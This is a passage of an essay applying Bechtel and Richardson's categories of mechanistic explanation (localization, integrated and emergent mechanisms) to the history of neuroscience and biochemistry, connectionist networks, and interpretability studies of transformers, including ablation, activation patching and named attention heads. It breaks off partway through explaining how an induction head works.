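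Beginning in 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel used recordings from single neurons to show that cells in the region Munk had identified with vision responded mainly to edges. Detecting edges is only a small part of seeing, so they and others looked further forward in the brain and found areas in the temporal and parietal cortex that respond to motion, colour, shape or the identity of an object. Much of what Lashley had regarded as general-purpose cortex was therefore specialized.

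These discoveries are stronger evidence against Lashley's view of the association areas than against his view of memory. If neurons in one area respond to motion and neurons in another respond to colour, the two areas are not interchangeable, but this does not show where a rat stores its memory of a maze. A neuron's response alone also does not establish what the neuron contributes to the animal's behaviour.

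The recordings did not support a simple chain of areas either. Bechtel points out that the visual system has as many connections running backwards as forwards, and even more running sideways. He compares the brain to a small-world network, in which most connections are local but a few long ones link distant regions. Neighbouring neurons can specialize together, while activity elsewhere can still change what they do. On this view, brain areas have their own operations, but we have to describe them partly in terms of the rest of the system.

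### Warburg, Wieland and cellular respiration

In the 1920s biochemists had a similar dispute about cellular respiration, in which food reacts with oxygen. Food molecules and oxygen don't react readily on their own, so something in the cell has to activate them. Otto Warburg thought that an enzyme containing iron activated the oxygen, while Heinrich Wieland thought that enzymes activated the hydrogen in the food. When Warburg won the Nobel Prize in 1931, Time magazine described a ten-year quarrel over whether respiration requires iron.

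Warburg could not isolate the enzyme because cells contain so little of it, about one gram of its iron in ten million grams of cell material. *The oxygen-transferring ferment of respiration* (Warburg, 1931) describes how he instead studied it in living cells, using substances that reversibly block it. Cyanide stops respiration by binding to the iron. In the dark, carbon monoxide also stops respiration, by competing with oxygen for the iron, but in 1926 Warburg and Fritz Kubowitz found that respiration resumed when they shone light on the cells.

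Chemists already knew that light splits carbon monoxide from iron compounds, so light's ability to restore respiration was strong evidence that the enzyme contained iron. Warburg also used this effect to identify the enzyme. The more strongly the enzyme absorbs a wavelength, the better that wavelength restores respiration. By comparing wavelengths, his group worked out the enzyme's absorption spectrum, although nobody had seen the enzyme itself. The spectrum matched those of a family of iron compounds related to the red pigment in blood.

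Wieland's side had good evidence too. Torsten Thunberg mixed tissue extract with a blue dye and a substance that cells oxidize, and kept oxygen out. The dye lost its colour because it took up hydrogen from the other substance. Enzymes in the tissue could therefore start the process without oxygen.

Both men had found a real part of respiration and mistaken it for the essential one. Warburg called his enzyme the "respiratory enzyme". Blocking it with cyanide stopped respiration altogether, which seemed to justify the name, but blocking any other indispensable step would have done the same. Test-tube experiments were better evidence, and they showed that iron could not work alone. It reacted with the cell's fuel only when Warburg added another, unidentified enzyme to activate the fuel. In his Nobel lecture he accepted that this activation came first, as Wieland and Thunberg had proposed, and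 said that iron was "not the whole story of respiration".

Biochemists combined the two accounts into a chain. Enzymes of the kind Wieland had proposed remove hydrogen from food, and a series of carriers passes it, or the electrons from it, to Warburg's enzyme and finally to oxygen. The carriers include the cytochromes, iron-containing pigments that David Keilin described in 1925. Warburg later studied the other end of the chain, and *Warburg, Otto Heinrich* dates his discovery of the active group in some of the hydrogen-transferring enzymes to 1935. His original enzyme became known as cytochrome oxidase because it reacts with cytochrome, not directly with food. Its location in the cell had not changed, but biochemists now assigned it one step instead of the whole process.

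### Five kinds of failure

The failures in these histories fall into five kinds. Each could also occur in a study of a neural network, and the last column gives invented examples.

| Mistake | Historical example | What it would look like in a network study |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning the wrong function | Gall placed sexual love in the cerebellum. | A researcher calls an attention head a "French head" because it is active on French text, when it actually tracks accented letters in any language. |
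| Choosing too coarse a part | Flourens treated the hemispheres as one organ of intelligence. | A researcher assigns a task to a whole layer when only one head in that layer performs it. |
| Taking a symptom for a function | Localizers assumed that an area performs whatever ability its removal destroys. | A researcher ablates a neuron, sees the model stop closing brackets, and calls it the bracket-closing neuron, when its removal merely disrupted a later component. |
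| Taking a step for the whole | Warburg called one enzyme in the chain the respiratory enzyme. | A researcher finds a head that carries the words "Eiffel Tower" to the last position and concludes that this head stores the tower's location. |
| Damaging too much | Flourens's slices cut across many areas at once. | A researcher ablates dozens of heads together, finds every ability impaired, and concludes that all the heads share all the tasks. |

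One claim can involve several of these mistakes, as when Broca mistook one contributor to speech for the whole of it and also inferred its function from a symptom. The last mistake, unlike the others, can make a system with specialized parts seem to have none. Lashley's maze could have misled him in a similar way, though the problem would have been too broad a measure rather than too large a lesion.

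Failed localization claims sometimes led to holism. After scientists rejected Gall, they spent decades discouraging attempts to divide up the cortex and called people who tried "neophrenologists". Ylikoski warns against a similar reaction today. He agrees that many studies localize cognitive functions on weak evidence, but he doesn't think this discredits the whole effort to localize them.

More often, researchers responded to a failure by dividing the system more finely, which sometimes required a better instrument. During the Russo-Japanese War, the ophthalmologist Tatsuji Inouye assessed how much sight wounded Japanese soldiers had lost, so that the government could set their pensions. A new Russian rifle fired bullets that passed through the skull without shattering, leaving small entry and exit wounds. Inouye used these wounds to trace each bullet's path through the brain. By comparing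 the damage in 29 patients with the parts of the visual field in which they were blind, he mapped the visual field onto the visual cortex. Larger wounds would have blurred this map by destroying many neighbouring parts of the cortex at once.

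## Where do networks with distributed representations belong?

Dividing a system more finely helps only if the smaller parts have tasks of their own. In the 1980s the connectionists, a group of psychologists and computer scientists, built artificial networks whose smallest parts often have no such tasks. These networks modelled memory, reading and grammar with many simple units, each of which adds up signals from other units and passes on the result. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit excites or inhibits another. Bechtel and Richardson call explanations of such networks "emergent mechanism", not "integrated mechanism".

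### Local and distributed representation

The simplest way to represent things in a network is to give each thing its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. In a distributed representation, each thing has its own pattern of activity over many units, and each unit is part of the patterns for many things.

A conventional computer stores a copy of each item at an address. In a distributed network, an inactive pattern does not exist anywhere. The network can recreate it because training changed the weights, but each weight helps to store many patterns, so no single place holds a particular memory. Lashley had come to a similar view after his experiments on rats. *The Appeal of PDP* (1986), which introduces the connectionists' parallel distributed processing (PDP) approach, quotes his remark that "there are no special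 cells reserved for special memories" but also says that he overstated the case for equipotentiality.

Shared weights let a network generalize. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If the pattern for gorillas is similar to the one for chimpanzees, the same weight changes make the network more likely to respond that gorillas like onions too. In a network with one unit per ape, changing the chimpanzee unit's connections doesn't affect the gorilla unit, so the designer has to add another process to generalize.

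Hinton and colleagues thought distributed representation was compatible with the evidence that brain functions are localized. They expected a large system to have separate modules for very different kinds of things, such as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module. To store the fact about what chimpanzees like, for instance, a network could use one group of units for whoever does the liking and another for whatever they like. Each group can represent any item as a pattern across its units, so an item has no specific location within a group, but each role is located in its own group. They call this arrangement "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Failing to find a memory in any single unit is therefore not evidence that larger groups of units lack separate tasks.

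A code can also be distributed in one respect and local in another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the example of a network with units for features such as "has hooves" and "swims". The code for a horse is a pattern over many units, but each unit still has an obvious meaning. Hidden units, which lie between a network's input and its output, often have no such meaning.

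Paul Smolensky's *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988) argues that in networks whose units have no obvious meanings, everyday concepts correspond to patterns over many units, and exact laws can be stated only for the units. An explanation in terms of concepts and rules would then be an approximation, much as Newtonian mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. If Smolensky is right, a researcher who divides a network's task into recognizable steps will get at best a roughly correct account, however good the methods.

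### Two memories in the same weights

The philosopher Tim van Gelder thought that connectionists had used "distributed" to mean two things. A representation may simply be spread out over many units or weights, or it may be superposed, meaning that the same units or weights represent several items at once. Van Gelder took superposition to be the essence of distribution. He discussed the term in his thesis, *Distributed Representation*, and in a 1991 essay, *What Is the "D" in "PDP"?*

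Suppose one memory uses a hundred weights and a second uses a different hundred. Both are spread out, but a researcher who found the right hundred weights could delete one memory and leave the other intact. This is impossible when the memories are superposed in the same weights. Andy Clark argued in *Superpositional connectionism* (1993) that superposition makes distributed networks distinctive, since conventional programs can also break items into small features. Anthropic's *Distributed Representations* (2023) relates this older literature to superposition in transformers.

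*The Appeal of PDP* includes an example small enough to check by hand. Four units represent how an object looks and four represent how it smells. Each sight unit connects to each smell unit, so there are sixteen weights. The patterns for a rose and a steak are as follows.

| | Sight | Smell |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | +1, −1, −1, +1 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| Steak | −1, +1, −1, +1 | −1, +1, +1, −1 |

To store the rose, one multiplies each sight value by each smell value and divides by four. This gives the first matrix below, in which each row belongs to a smell unit and each column to a sight unit. The second matrix stores the steak in the same way. To store both, one adds them:

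$$\frac14\begin{pmatrix}-1&1&1&-1\\-1&1&1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}+\frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&1&-1\\-1&1&-1&1\\-1&1&-1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&-1\\-1&1&0&0\\0&0&-1&1\\1&-1&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

When the network receives the sight of the rose, the first smell unit computes 0.5 × (−1) − 0.5 × (+1) = −1, which is correct. The other three units also give the right values, and the same weights turn the sight of the steak into its smell.

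Eight of the sixteen weights are now zero, and the network uses all of the other eight to recall both smells, so no set of weights belongs to the rose alone. Deleting any one of the eight damages both memories equally. For example, without the first weight of 0.5, the first smell unit gives −0.5 instead of −1 for both the rose and the steak.

The two memories are still separate in another sense. Applying the steak matrix to the sight of the rose gives zero for every smell unit, so the steak memory has no effect when the network recalls the rose. One could also erase the steak memory by subtracting its matrix from the total. The separation is perfect only because the two sight patterns are uncorrelated. Similar patterns would affect each other's recall, which can be useful, as with the apes, or can cause errors.

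The zeros in the combined matrix also show that the network is split into two halves that do not interact. The first and third smell units receive signals only from the third and fourth sight units, while the second and fourth smell units receive signals only from the first and second. By Simon's standard, the network is therefore fully decomposable. One half produces the part of the smell that roses and steaks have in common, and the other produces the part that differs. A researcher looking for a rose part and a steak part would find neither, but could still localize two subtasks by dividing the task differently. This clean split happens to result from these particular patterns, and larger networks will rarely have one, but it shows that a network can superpose items and still have localized subtasks.

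### Why networks come after integrated mechanisms

Bechtel and Richardson discuss parallel distributed processing in chapter 9 of their book, after the chapters on integrated mechanisms. According to the contents list on AbeBooks, the chapter's introduction is titled "Dispensing with Modules" and its conclusion "Mechanistic Explanations without Functional Decomposition and Localization". The chapter also covers gene regulatory networks and the nineteenth-century neurologist John Hughlings Jackson's account of the nervous system, so the category is not limited to connectionist models.

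The main reason for this placement is that the units of a connectionist network all perform the same kind of operation. In fermentation, by contrast, each enzyme drives a different reaction, and a biochemist can say which step it contributes. Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, reports that van Gelder and Robert Port draw the same contrast between networks and dynamical models, which typically have a few components that do quite different things. A network's units differ mainly in the weights of their connections to other units, so describing one unit alone explains almost nothing about how the network turns a sight into a smell.

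A scientist can still explain such a network by listing its units and connections, stating the rule each unit follows, and showing by calculation or simulation that together they produce the behaviour. The arithmetic for the rose is an explanation of this kind. It is complete, but it doesn't assign a recognizable subtask to any unit. In the terms used for the living cell, it decomposes the network structurally but not functionally.

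Explaining a network with distributed representations is still mechanistic on the minimal definition of a mechanism, because organized parts are responsible for the phenomenon. But Bechtel wrote in 1997 that a model is mechanistic if it makes components responsible for specific tasks, and an emergent mechanism has no such components. A year later he wrote that connectionist models are models of mechanisms. The simplest way to reconcile these statements is to count adding up signals as a specific task, but then every network meets the definition, and it no longer distinguishes between kinds of explanation.

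Emergent mechanisms are also not simply more integrated than integrated ones. Integration in fermentation depends on later steps affecting earlier ones. The rose network has no such feedback, because its signals run only from sight to smell. Other connectionist networks have plenty of feedback but also have units with obvious functions. *The Appeal of PDP* describes a model of reading with one unit for each letter in each position and one for each word. When the model receives "WOR" followed by a smudged letter that could be R or K, the letter units activate the unit for "WORK", which strengthens the K unit until it suppresses the R unit. The letter and word units depend on each other, much as the steps of fermentation do.

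Whether units have tasks is therefore a separate question from whether there is feedback. The classification of particular networks below uses Bechtel and Richardson's terms but is not their own.

| | Signals run one way | Signals also run back |
|---|---|---|
| **Units have recognizable tasks** | Networks that combine simple logical operations (complex localization) | The model of reading (integrated mechanism) |
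| **Units have no recognizable tasks** | The rose and steak network (emergent mechanism) | Jeffrey Elman's grammar network, described below (emergent mechanism) |

### A network that stores sixteen propositions

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1991), William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon used a small network to argue that distributed storage is incompatible with ordinary beliefs. They start from how we explain people's actions. Someone may have two reasons for going to the office, to send messages and to talk to an assistant, yet go for only one of them. This makes sense only if beliefs are separate states, so that one can cause an action while the other does nothing. Ramsey, Stich and Garon call this propositional modularity.

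Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a network on sixteen propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills", some true and some false. The network had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded each proposition as a string of sixteen digits and trained the network until its output was close to 1 for the true propositions and close to 0 for the false ones. Every input unit is connected to every hidden unit, and every hidden unit to the output unit, so there are only 68 connections. All of the network's information about dogs, cats and fish is in the weights of these connections and the thresholds of the units.

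Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that no part of this network represents any one proposition. Each weight helps to store many propositions, so it makes no sense to ask whether the network's information about fur, and not about gills, caused a particular output. They also trained a second network on the same sixteen propositions and one more. Its weights were different throughout, and they could find no common feature in the two networks' units and weights that corresponded to storing "Dogs have fur". They concluded that if human memory works like this, people do not have beliefs as we ordinarily think of them.

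Ramsey, Stich and Garon rejected the reply that the belief is the pattern of hidden activity that appears when the network processes the proposition. They objected that such patterns are temporary, whereas people go on believing that dogs have fur when they are asleep or thinking about something else.

In *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel (1994) offered a counterexample to the claim that if the weights that store one item are active, every item stored in them is active too. The rose and steak network can serve as another. When it recalls the smell of the rose, all eight non-zero weights are active, but the steak memory contributes exactly zero. Superposed items can therefore have separate effects. This argument is harder to apply to the network of sixteen propositions, because its hidden units do not simply add up their inputs, and so one cannot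 write its weights as a sum of sixteen independent memories in the same way.

In *Connectionist Minds* (1990), Clark replied that Ramsey, Stich and Garon had looked for beliefs at the wrong level. Two networks may have entirely different weights and still organize their hidden activity in the same way. His evidence came from a network that reads aloud.

### NETtalk and its clusters

Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg described NETtalk in *Parallel Networks That Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987). Its input was seven characters of text, and its output was a code for the sound of the middle one. It needed the surrounding characters because a letter such as "c" sounds different in "cat" and "city". The version they analysed most closely had 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 26 output units. After training on a list of 1,000 common words, it got about 95 percent of the sounds right.

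Examining individual hidden units explained only a little. About a fifth of them were strongly active for any given input. One responded only to vowels, but most contributed to several unrelated regularities.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg then looked at all 80 hidden units together. For each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" with the sound of "k", they calculated the average activity of every unit, which gave 79 lists of 80 numbers. A clustering procedure grouped the lists that were most alike, then repeatedly combined the most similar groups. The largest division separated all the vowels from all the consonants. Vowels then grouped mainly by letter, while consonants grouped more by sound. Nobody had given the network these categories as labels for its hidden units.

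They repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The final weights were completely different, but the clusters were nearly the same. This weakens the second part of Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument, because it shows that networks with different weights can share an organization that matters for the task. It weakens the first part less, because the clusters, such as the one for vowels, describe temporary patterns of activity rather than stored propositions.

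### Are the clusters localized?

Bechtel's view of a similar case suggests that they might be. Elman trained a network to predict the next word in a sentence. Its hidden units receive a copy of their own previous activity along with each new word, so the network has some record of what came before. It could predict, for example, that the main verb in "boys who Mary chases feed cats" has to be plural, even though the singular "Mary" is closer to it. Elman used a statistical method, principal components analysis, to find the main ways in which the joint activity of the 70 hidden units varied, rather than trying to interpret each unit separately. He could then see where the patterns for "boys hear boy" and "boy hears boys" differed.

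Bechtel counts this as decomposition and localization. Elman used linguistics to divide the task, treating subject-verb agreement as one subtask. He could not find a component responsible for agreement, but he showed that the hidden patterns contained the information needed for it. Bechtel is much more willing to find localization here than he and Richardson were in the closing title of chapter 9, published five years earlier. The two views differ partly because they use "localization" in different senses. An enzyme performs an operation, whereas a difference between patterns carries information that some operation might use.

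Finding the information does not prove that the network uses it. NETtalk's output must depend on the hidden patterns, since the output units receive input only through the hidden units, but clustering only measures how alike those patterns are. The gap between vowels and consonants could be large because many small differences add up, even if the output units respond to only some of them. The hidden layer also sorts its inputs all at once, so the clusters do not divide pronunciation into steps.

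A stronger test would be to find the direction in the space of hidden activity that best separates vowels from consonants, and remove only that component from every pattern. If NETtalk then confused vowels with consonants but still distinguished one vowel from another, we would have good reason to assign the vowel-consonant distinction to that direction. Ylikoski's account of localization would allow this. But the direction would be an unusual part, because it would be spread over most of the 80 units and share them with every other direction the network uses, so nobody could remove it alone by cutting out units.

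Without a result of this kind, it is reasonable to apply the label "emergent mechanism" to NETtalk's units but premature to apply it to NETtalk as a whole. Whether a network fits Bechtel and Richardson's category depends on how it is divided into parts, and cluster analysis suggests that units may be the wrong parts to choose.

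## How could one tell which category a trained network falls into?

Philosophers have applied decomposition and localization to trained networks, but without using Bechtel and Richardson's categories. Using the categories requires tests that a researcher could run on a proposed part.

### Decomposition and localization applied to networks

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study a complex network much as biologists study an organism. Programmers choose how many layers there are and how they connect, but training creates the structure that produces the behaviour, which nobody knows in advance. Kästner and Crook want researchers to find that structure through decomposition and localization, then try to rebuild the system from what they have learned (recomposition). A part can be a neuron, a layer, a circuit or a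 pattern across many neurons.

Their main example is research that Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published in 2020 and 2021 on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. For each neuron in the early layers, the researchers generated an image that activated it as strongly as possible. They used these images to sort the neurons into families, such as those that respond to lines or to curves. Then they traced the curve detectors' connections back to the input and found that simple edge detectors feed line detectors, which feed curve detectors. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences can describe what it does.

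The researchers also considered whether the neurons might be detecting a few particular curved objects rather than curves in general. They tested the neurons on artificial curves and found that the response did not depend on colour or on whether the shape was filled in. One researcher then set the weights of an untrained network by hand, following the description of the circuit, and the resulting curve detectors responded very much like the trained ones.

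Rabiza's (2026) paper on explainable AI, *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, discusses the same research and a 2023 study by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the activity of 512 neurons in a small language model as more than 4,000 features, which people found much easier to interpret than the neurons. Rabiza is more cautious than Kästner and Crook about larger networks. The curve study explained a family of ten neurons in a network with 22 layers, and Anthropic's language model had only one layer.

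Both works cite Bechtel and Richardson for the heuristics, but neither uses the progression from direct localization to complex localization to integrated systems. Kästner and Crook call decomposability a matter of degree, and think one can find out how decomposable a network is only by trying to decompose it. Rabiza suggests that complex networks may resemble non-decomposable systems, in which what each component does depends heavily on interactions with many others, and recommends explaining those cases by the overall pattern of connections. This overlooks integrated mechanisms such as fermentation, whose parts have identifiable subtasks even though they need one another to perform them. Finding strong interactions is therefore not yet a reason to stop trying to explain a network by its parts.

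### Three questions about a proposed part

Bechtel and Richardson's distinction between component and integrated systems suggests three questions about any part that a researcher proposes:

1. Can one state the part's operation by itself?
2. Does the operation stay the same from one input to another?
3. Can one state what the part contributes to the task without naming other parts?

The questions are not Bechtel and Richardson's own, and neither is this way of matching the answers to their categories:

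| | Operation | Across inputs | Contribution to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct localization** | Can be stated alone | Stays the same | One part does the whole task |
| **Complex localization** | Can be stated alone | Stays the same | Each part has a subtask that can be stated alone |
| **Integrated system** | Can be stated at least roughly | May change with what other parts do | Cannot be stated without naming other parts |
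| **Emergent mechanism** | Can be stated only as arithmetic | The arithmetic stays the same | No part has a recognizable subtask |

A useful answer to the first question must describe a component's operation in terms that bear on the task, such as "responds to curves". If any description counted, the question would be too easy, because one can always write down the formula that an attention head or any unit in the rose and steak network follows.

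The second question also depends on the description. Kästner and Crook discuss CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Researchers found that some of its neurons respond both to pictures and to written words. Someone who described such a neuron as detecting a certain kind of picture would find that it sometimes did something else. If the description is instead "responds to this thing, whether pictured or written", the neuron's operation stays the same in both cases, and the mistake about the apple makes sense.

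Answers to the third question must be allowed to mention what a part receives and what it passes on, because otherwise every step in a chain would fail. A biochemist can say that an enzyme turns acetaldehyde into alcohol, which names two substances but no other enzyme. One can likewise say that an edge detector in InceptionV1 signals an edge at a certain angle. The curve circuit therefore looks like a complex localization of curve detection. The researchers traced the connections back towards the input and not forward to the answer, so their work does not settle what the curve detectors contribute when the network recognizes a dog.

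### Two designs that ablation cannot tell apart

Ablation cannot always answer the third question, though Baxendale suggests that it might. In a nearly decomposable system, one could disturb a single component, see a direct effect on the whole, and attribute the failure to that component. In an integrated system, such as the flock of birds, this may not work. A small example shows that a system can respond to ablation exactly as a simple chain does even when neither of its parts has a contribution that one can state separately.

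Suppose a network has to report a signal *x*, which is +1 or −1 equally often. In the first design, a chain, part A computes *x* and part B copies A's value to the output. The second design is a joint code. It uses another sign, *r*, which is also +1 or −1 equally often and has nothing to do with *x*. One part computes *a* = *x* × *r*, the other computes *b* = *r*, and the output is *a* times *b*. Since *r* × *r* is always 1, the output is always correct:

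$$a \times b = (x \times r) \times r = x$$

Cryptographers use the same idea in the one-time pad, where the encrypted message and the key are each meaningless without the other. In a real network, *r* could be a property of the text that is irrelevant to the task, such as whether the number of words is even, rather than a random value.

To ablate a part, the researcher replaces its value with a random sign. The table shows the results, along with some other measurements.

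| | Chain | Joint code |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | | |
| No intervention | 100% | 100% |
| First part randomized | 50% | 50% |
| Second part randomized | 50% | 50% |
| Both parts randomized | 50% | 50% |
| **How often a part's value equals *x*** | | |
| First part | 100% | 50% |
| Second part | 100% | 50% |
| **How often a patch from a run with the opposite *x* reverses the output** | | |
| First part patched | 100% | 50% |
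| Both parts patched | 100% | 100% |

Ablation gives the same results for both designs. Randomizing both parts does not distinguish them either, because randomizing one part already reduces the network to guessing between two values, which is right half the time.

Recording the parts does reveal a difference. In the chain, A's value correlates perfectly with *x*. In the joint code, *a* equals *x* when *r* is +1 and −*x* when *r* is −1, so its correlation with *x* over many inputs is zero. A researcher who looked only at *a* might take it for noise, even though randomizing it ruins the network's performance.

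The joint code passes the first two tests. The first part always multiplies *x* by *r*, but its contribution cannot be stated without referring to *b*, because when *a* is +1, *x* is +1 if *b* is +1 and −1 if *b* is −1. The contribution of *b* likewise depends on *a*, since *b* is only useful for reading *a*. So a part can perform a fixed operation and still depend on another part for its role in the task.

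Activation patching can also distinguish the designs. Suppose a researcher copies the first part's value from a run where *x* is +1 into a run where *x* is −1. In the chain, the output always changes to +1, but in the joint code it changes only if *r* is the same in both runs, which happens half the time. Copying both parts always changes the output to +1.

A careful researcher could easily miss a joint code, because researchers usually choose two prompts that differ only in what the task is about. If the prompts differ in *x* but share the same *r*, patching *a* will always reverse the output and patching *b* will never change it. The researcher would wrongly conclude that *a* carries the signal by itself and that *b* is irrelevant. To discover the joint code, the researcher has to vary *r* as well, even though it seems unrelated to the task.

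Recomposition would expose the mistake, because a network built so that *a* alone carried the signal would be wrong half the time when given the values of *a* from a wide range of inputs. But successful recomposition would not show which category the original network belongs to, because someone who understands how *a* and *b* work together can build the joint code by hand as easily as the chain.

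### Degrees of dependence and the choice of parts

Real networks will seldom be as clear-cut as these two designs. Suppose *r* is +1 on 90 percent of inputs instead of half. Then *a* equals *x* on those inputs, and a researcher who ignored *b* would have a nearly correct account of the network. *b* would seem to make only occasional corrections. If *r* were always +1, *b* would be unnecessary, and *a* would be a direct localization of the signal.

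The same arrangement can therefore range from fully joint to fully separable, depending on how predictable *r* is. This agrees with Bechtel and Richardson, who write that the parts of a component system operate "primarily" on their own principles, not entirely. Baxendale makes a similar distinction using terms from dynamic systems theory. A system is component dominant if what happens within its components matters more than the interactions among them, and interaction dominant if the interactions matter more. In the example, one can measure how separable the parts are by checking how often a description of one part alone gives the right answer.

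The result also depends on what counts as a part. Since Kästner and Crook allow parts to be distributed, a researcher could treat *a* and *b* together as one part, whose operation is to represent *x*. That part passes all three tests. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should not assume a network has a single true decomposition, and should judge a decomposition by how well it helps people understand, predict and change what the network does. A researcher who only wants to remove the signal *x* can treat the pair as a unit, but one who wants to know why changing *a* has opposite effects on different inputs has to consider *a* and *b* separately.

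But if researchers may group parts however they like, localization can never fail, because the network as a whole performs the task. The size of the smallest group that passes is more informative. If two components out of a thousand are enough, the network is close to decomposable for that task, even though neither component passes by itself. If the smallest group includes hundreds of components in every layer, saying that the task is located there explains very little.

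### Can a system be integrated without feedback?

Neither design has any feedback, whereas biological examples of integration usually have some. In one example Bechtel describes, cells break down glucose into acetyl-CoA, which enters the citric acid cycle. If the cell makes more acetyl-CoA than the cycle can use, the excess inhibits an enzyme earlier in the pathway, and production stops. Bechtel argues in *Mechanism and Biological Explanation* (2011) that sequential operations cannot explain how organisms maintain themselves, which requires cycles, including positive and negative feedback.

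A standard transformer has no cycles within a forward pass, the computation that leads from a text to one prediction. Each layer receives only the results of earlier layers, so randomizing every head in layer 20 does not change the activations in layer 10. This makes some kinds of damage easier to trace than in yeast, where blocking the last reaction of fermentation also stops earlier ones and can make a healthy enzyme look faulty.

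Whether this prevents a transformer from being integrated depends on which of Bechtel and Richardson's descriptions one uses. They describe an integrated mechanism as one in which later components also affect earlier ones, which a single forward pass cannot fit. But their definition of an integrated system requires only that "systemic organization is significantly involved in determining constituent functions". The joint code meets this definition without any feedback, because each part's contribution depends on how the network combines it with the other part. A transformer might satisfy one description or the other in at least three ways.

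A component's role may depend on context. What an attention head in a late layer does for a given text depends on what earlier components have added to its input. Bechtel makes the same point about biological parts, which operate differently under different conditions, often set by the organization around them. The head's fixed weights don't rule out this dependence on context, because an enzyme's chemical properties are fixed too.

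A head that behaves differently on French and English text may be responding only to the input, not to the other components. A better test is to keep the text the same, change the output of one other component, and see whether the head's contribution to the answer changes. In the joint code, reversing *b* alone reverses the effect of *a*. A transformer fits the definition of an integrated system if many of its components show large effects like this, and is closer to a component system if the effects are small.

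A second possibility is feedback through the text that the model writes. A language model produces one token, adds it to the text, and processes the longer text to produce the next. The late layers help choose each token, and the early layers receive it in the next pass. This fits Baxendale's description of feedback as a loop in which one component affects another and is later affected by it. It also fits the description of an integrated mechanism, since later components affect earlier ones, and if the late layers failed, the early layers would soon receive nonsensical text.

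This loop carries little information, because only the chosen token returns to the first layer. Heads can retrieve information from earlier positions, but they cannot send the results of a late layer back to an early one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the chosen token carries at most about 16 bits per pass, compared with the thousands of numbers in the vector at a single position. The loop also matters only for some phenomena. It plays no part when a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with the single token "Paris", but it may be essential when a model finds and corrects an error in a long written calculation. The same network could therefore be an integrated mechanism for the calculation but not for the fact about Paris.

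The third possibility is that the parts are integrated because they adapted to one another during training, like the parts of an evolved system. Training even involves a kind of feedback, because it works backwards from errors at the output to adjust the early layers.

If "determining constituent functions" meant causing parts to acquire their functions, training would make every network integrated, even one that had learned the simple chain. The category would then not distinguish one trained network from another. Bechtel and Richardson contrast integrated systems with systems whose parts operate on their own principles, which suggests that they mean how the parts work now, not how they came to work that way. On that reading, adaptation during training is not enough to make a network integrated.

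The chain shows that parts can be adapted to each other even when one can describe a part's contribution separately. Suppose one network learns the design described above, in which A computes *x* and B copies it. A second network learns the reverse convention, in which A computes −*x* and B changes the sign. Both networks always give the right answer. If a researcher combines A from the first network with B from the second, the result is always wrong, because the two parts adapted to different partners. But in each original network, A's value represents *x*, either directly or with the sign reversed, so one can still say what A does and what it contributes without mentioning B.

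## Are named attention heads direct localizations?

Interpretability researchers often name an attention head after what it appears to do. To call a head an "induction head" or a "retrieval head" is to claim that the model performs a function, that the head is a distinct part of the model, and that this head is responsible for the function. Attention weights are evidence about where a head gets its information, but only an intervention such as ablation can show whether the model's output depends on that head. Even if the output does depend on it, the head may perform only one step of the function, like the enzyme that Warburg took for the whole of respiration.

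The researchers who named these heads did not use Bechtel and Richardson's categories, so the classifications below are not theirs.

### Specialized heads in translation models

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot et al., 2019) studied transformers that translate English into Russian, German or French. It examined the 48 heads of the encoder, the half of the network that processes the English sentence. Some heads nearly always attended to a neighbouring word, while others attended to grammatically related words, such as the object of a verb. One head in the first layer attended mostly to the rarest words in the sentence.

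An attention head that tracks only word order can appear to track grammar, because an object often comes at a fixed distance from its verb. Voita and colleagues therefore compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at the most common distance. In one English-Russian model, the best head found a verb's object 78 percent of the time, while the rule found it 41 percent of the time. For the adjective that modifies a noun, the best head was right 74 percent of the time and the rule 72 percent, which is little evidence that the head tracks grammar.

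They then attached a gate to every encoder head and trained the model to close as many gates as possible without translating much worse. Closing 38 of the 48 lowered the model's BLEU score, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, by only 0.15 points. On film subtitles, a model with only four heads left open scored within 0.25 points of the full model. The heads with identifiable roles tended to be the last to be closed.

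The other 38 heads may have been contributing before they were pruned. The encoder continued to train while the gates closed, so the surviving heads could take over work from the lost ones, and some did. Heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammar as well. Pruning, like Goltz's experiments on dogs, therefore shows which parts a system can do without but can't establish what each part did before.

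Spare heads are also compatible with specialization. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model of attention in which a network needs about one head for each hidden feature of its task. Any heads beyond that number are redundant, although the others are strongly specialized.

### How an induction head works

An induction head helps a model continue a pattern that has occurred before. If token B followed token A earlier in a text, and A has just appeared again, the head makes B more likely:

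$$[A][B]\ldots[A] \rightarrow [B]$$

Elhage and colleagues found these heads in small transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. One of their test texts was the opening of *Harry Potter*, where the name "Dursleys" consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". When the name comes up a second time, the model can complete it as follows:

1. A **previous-token head** in the first layer has already copied information from each position to the next. The vector at the earlier "leys" therefore includes the information that the token before it was "urs".
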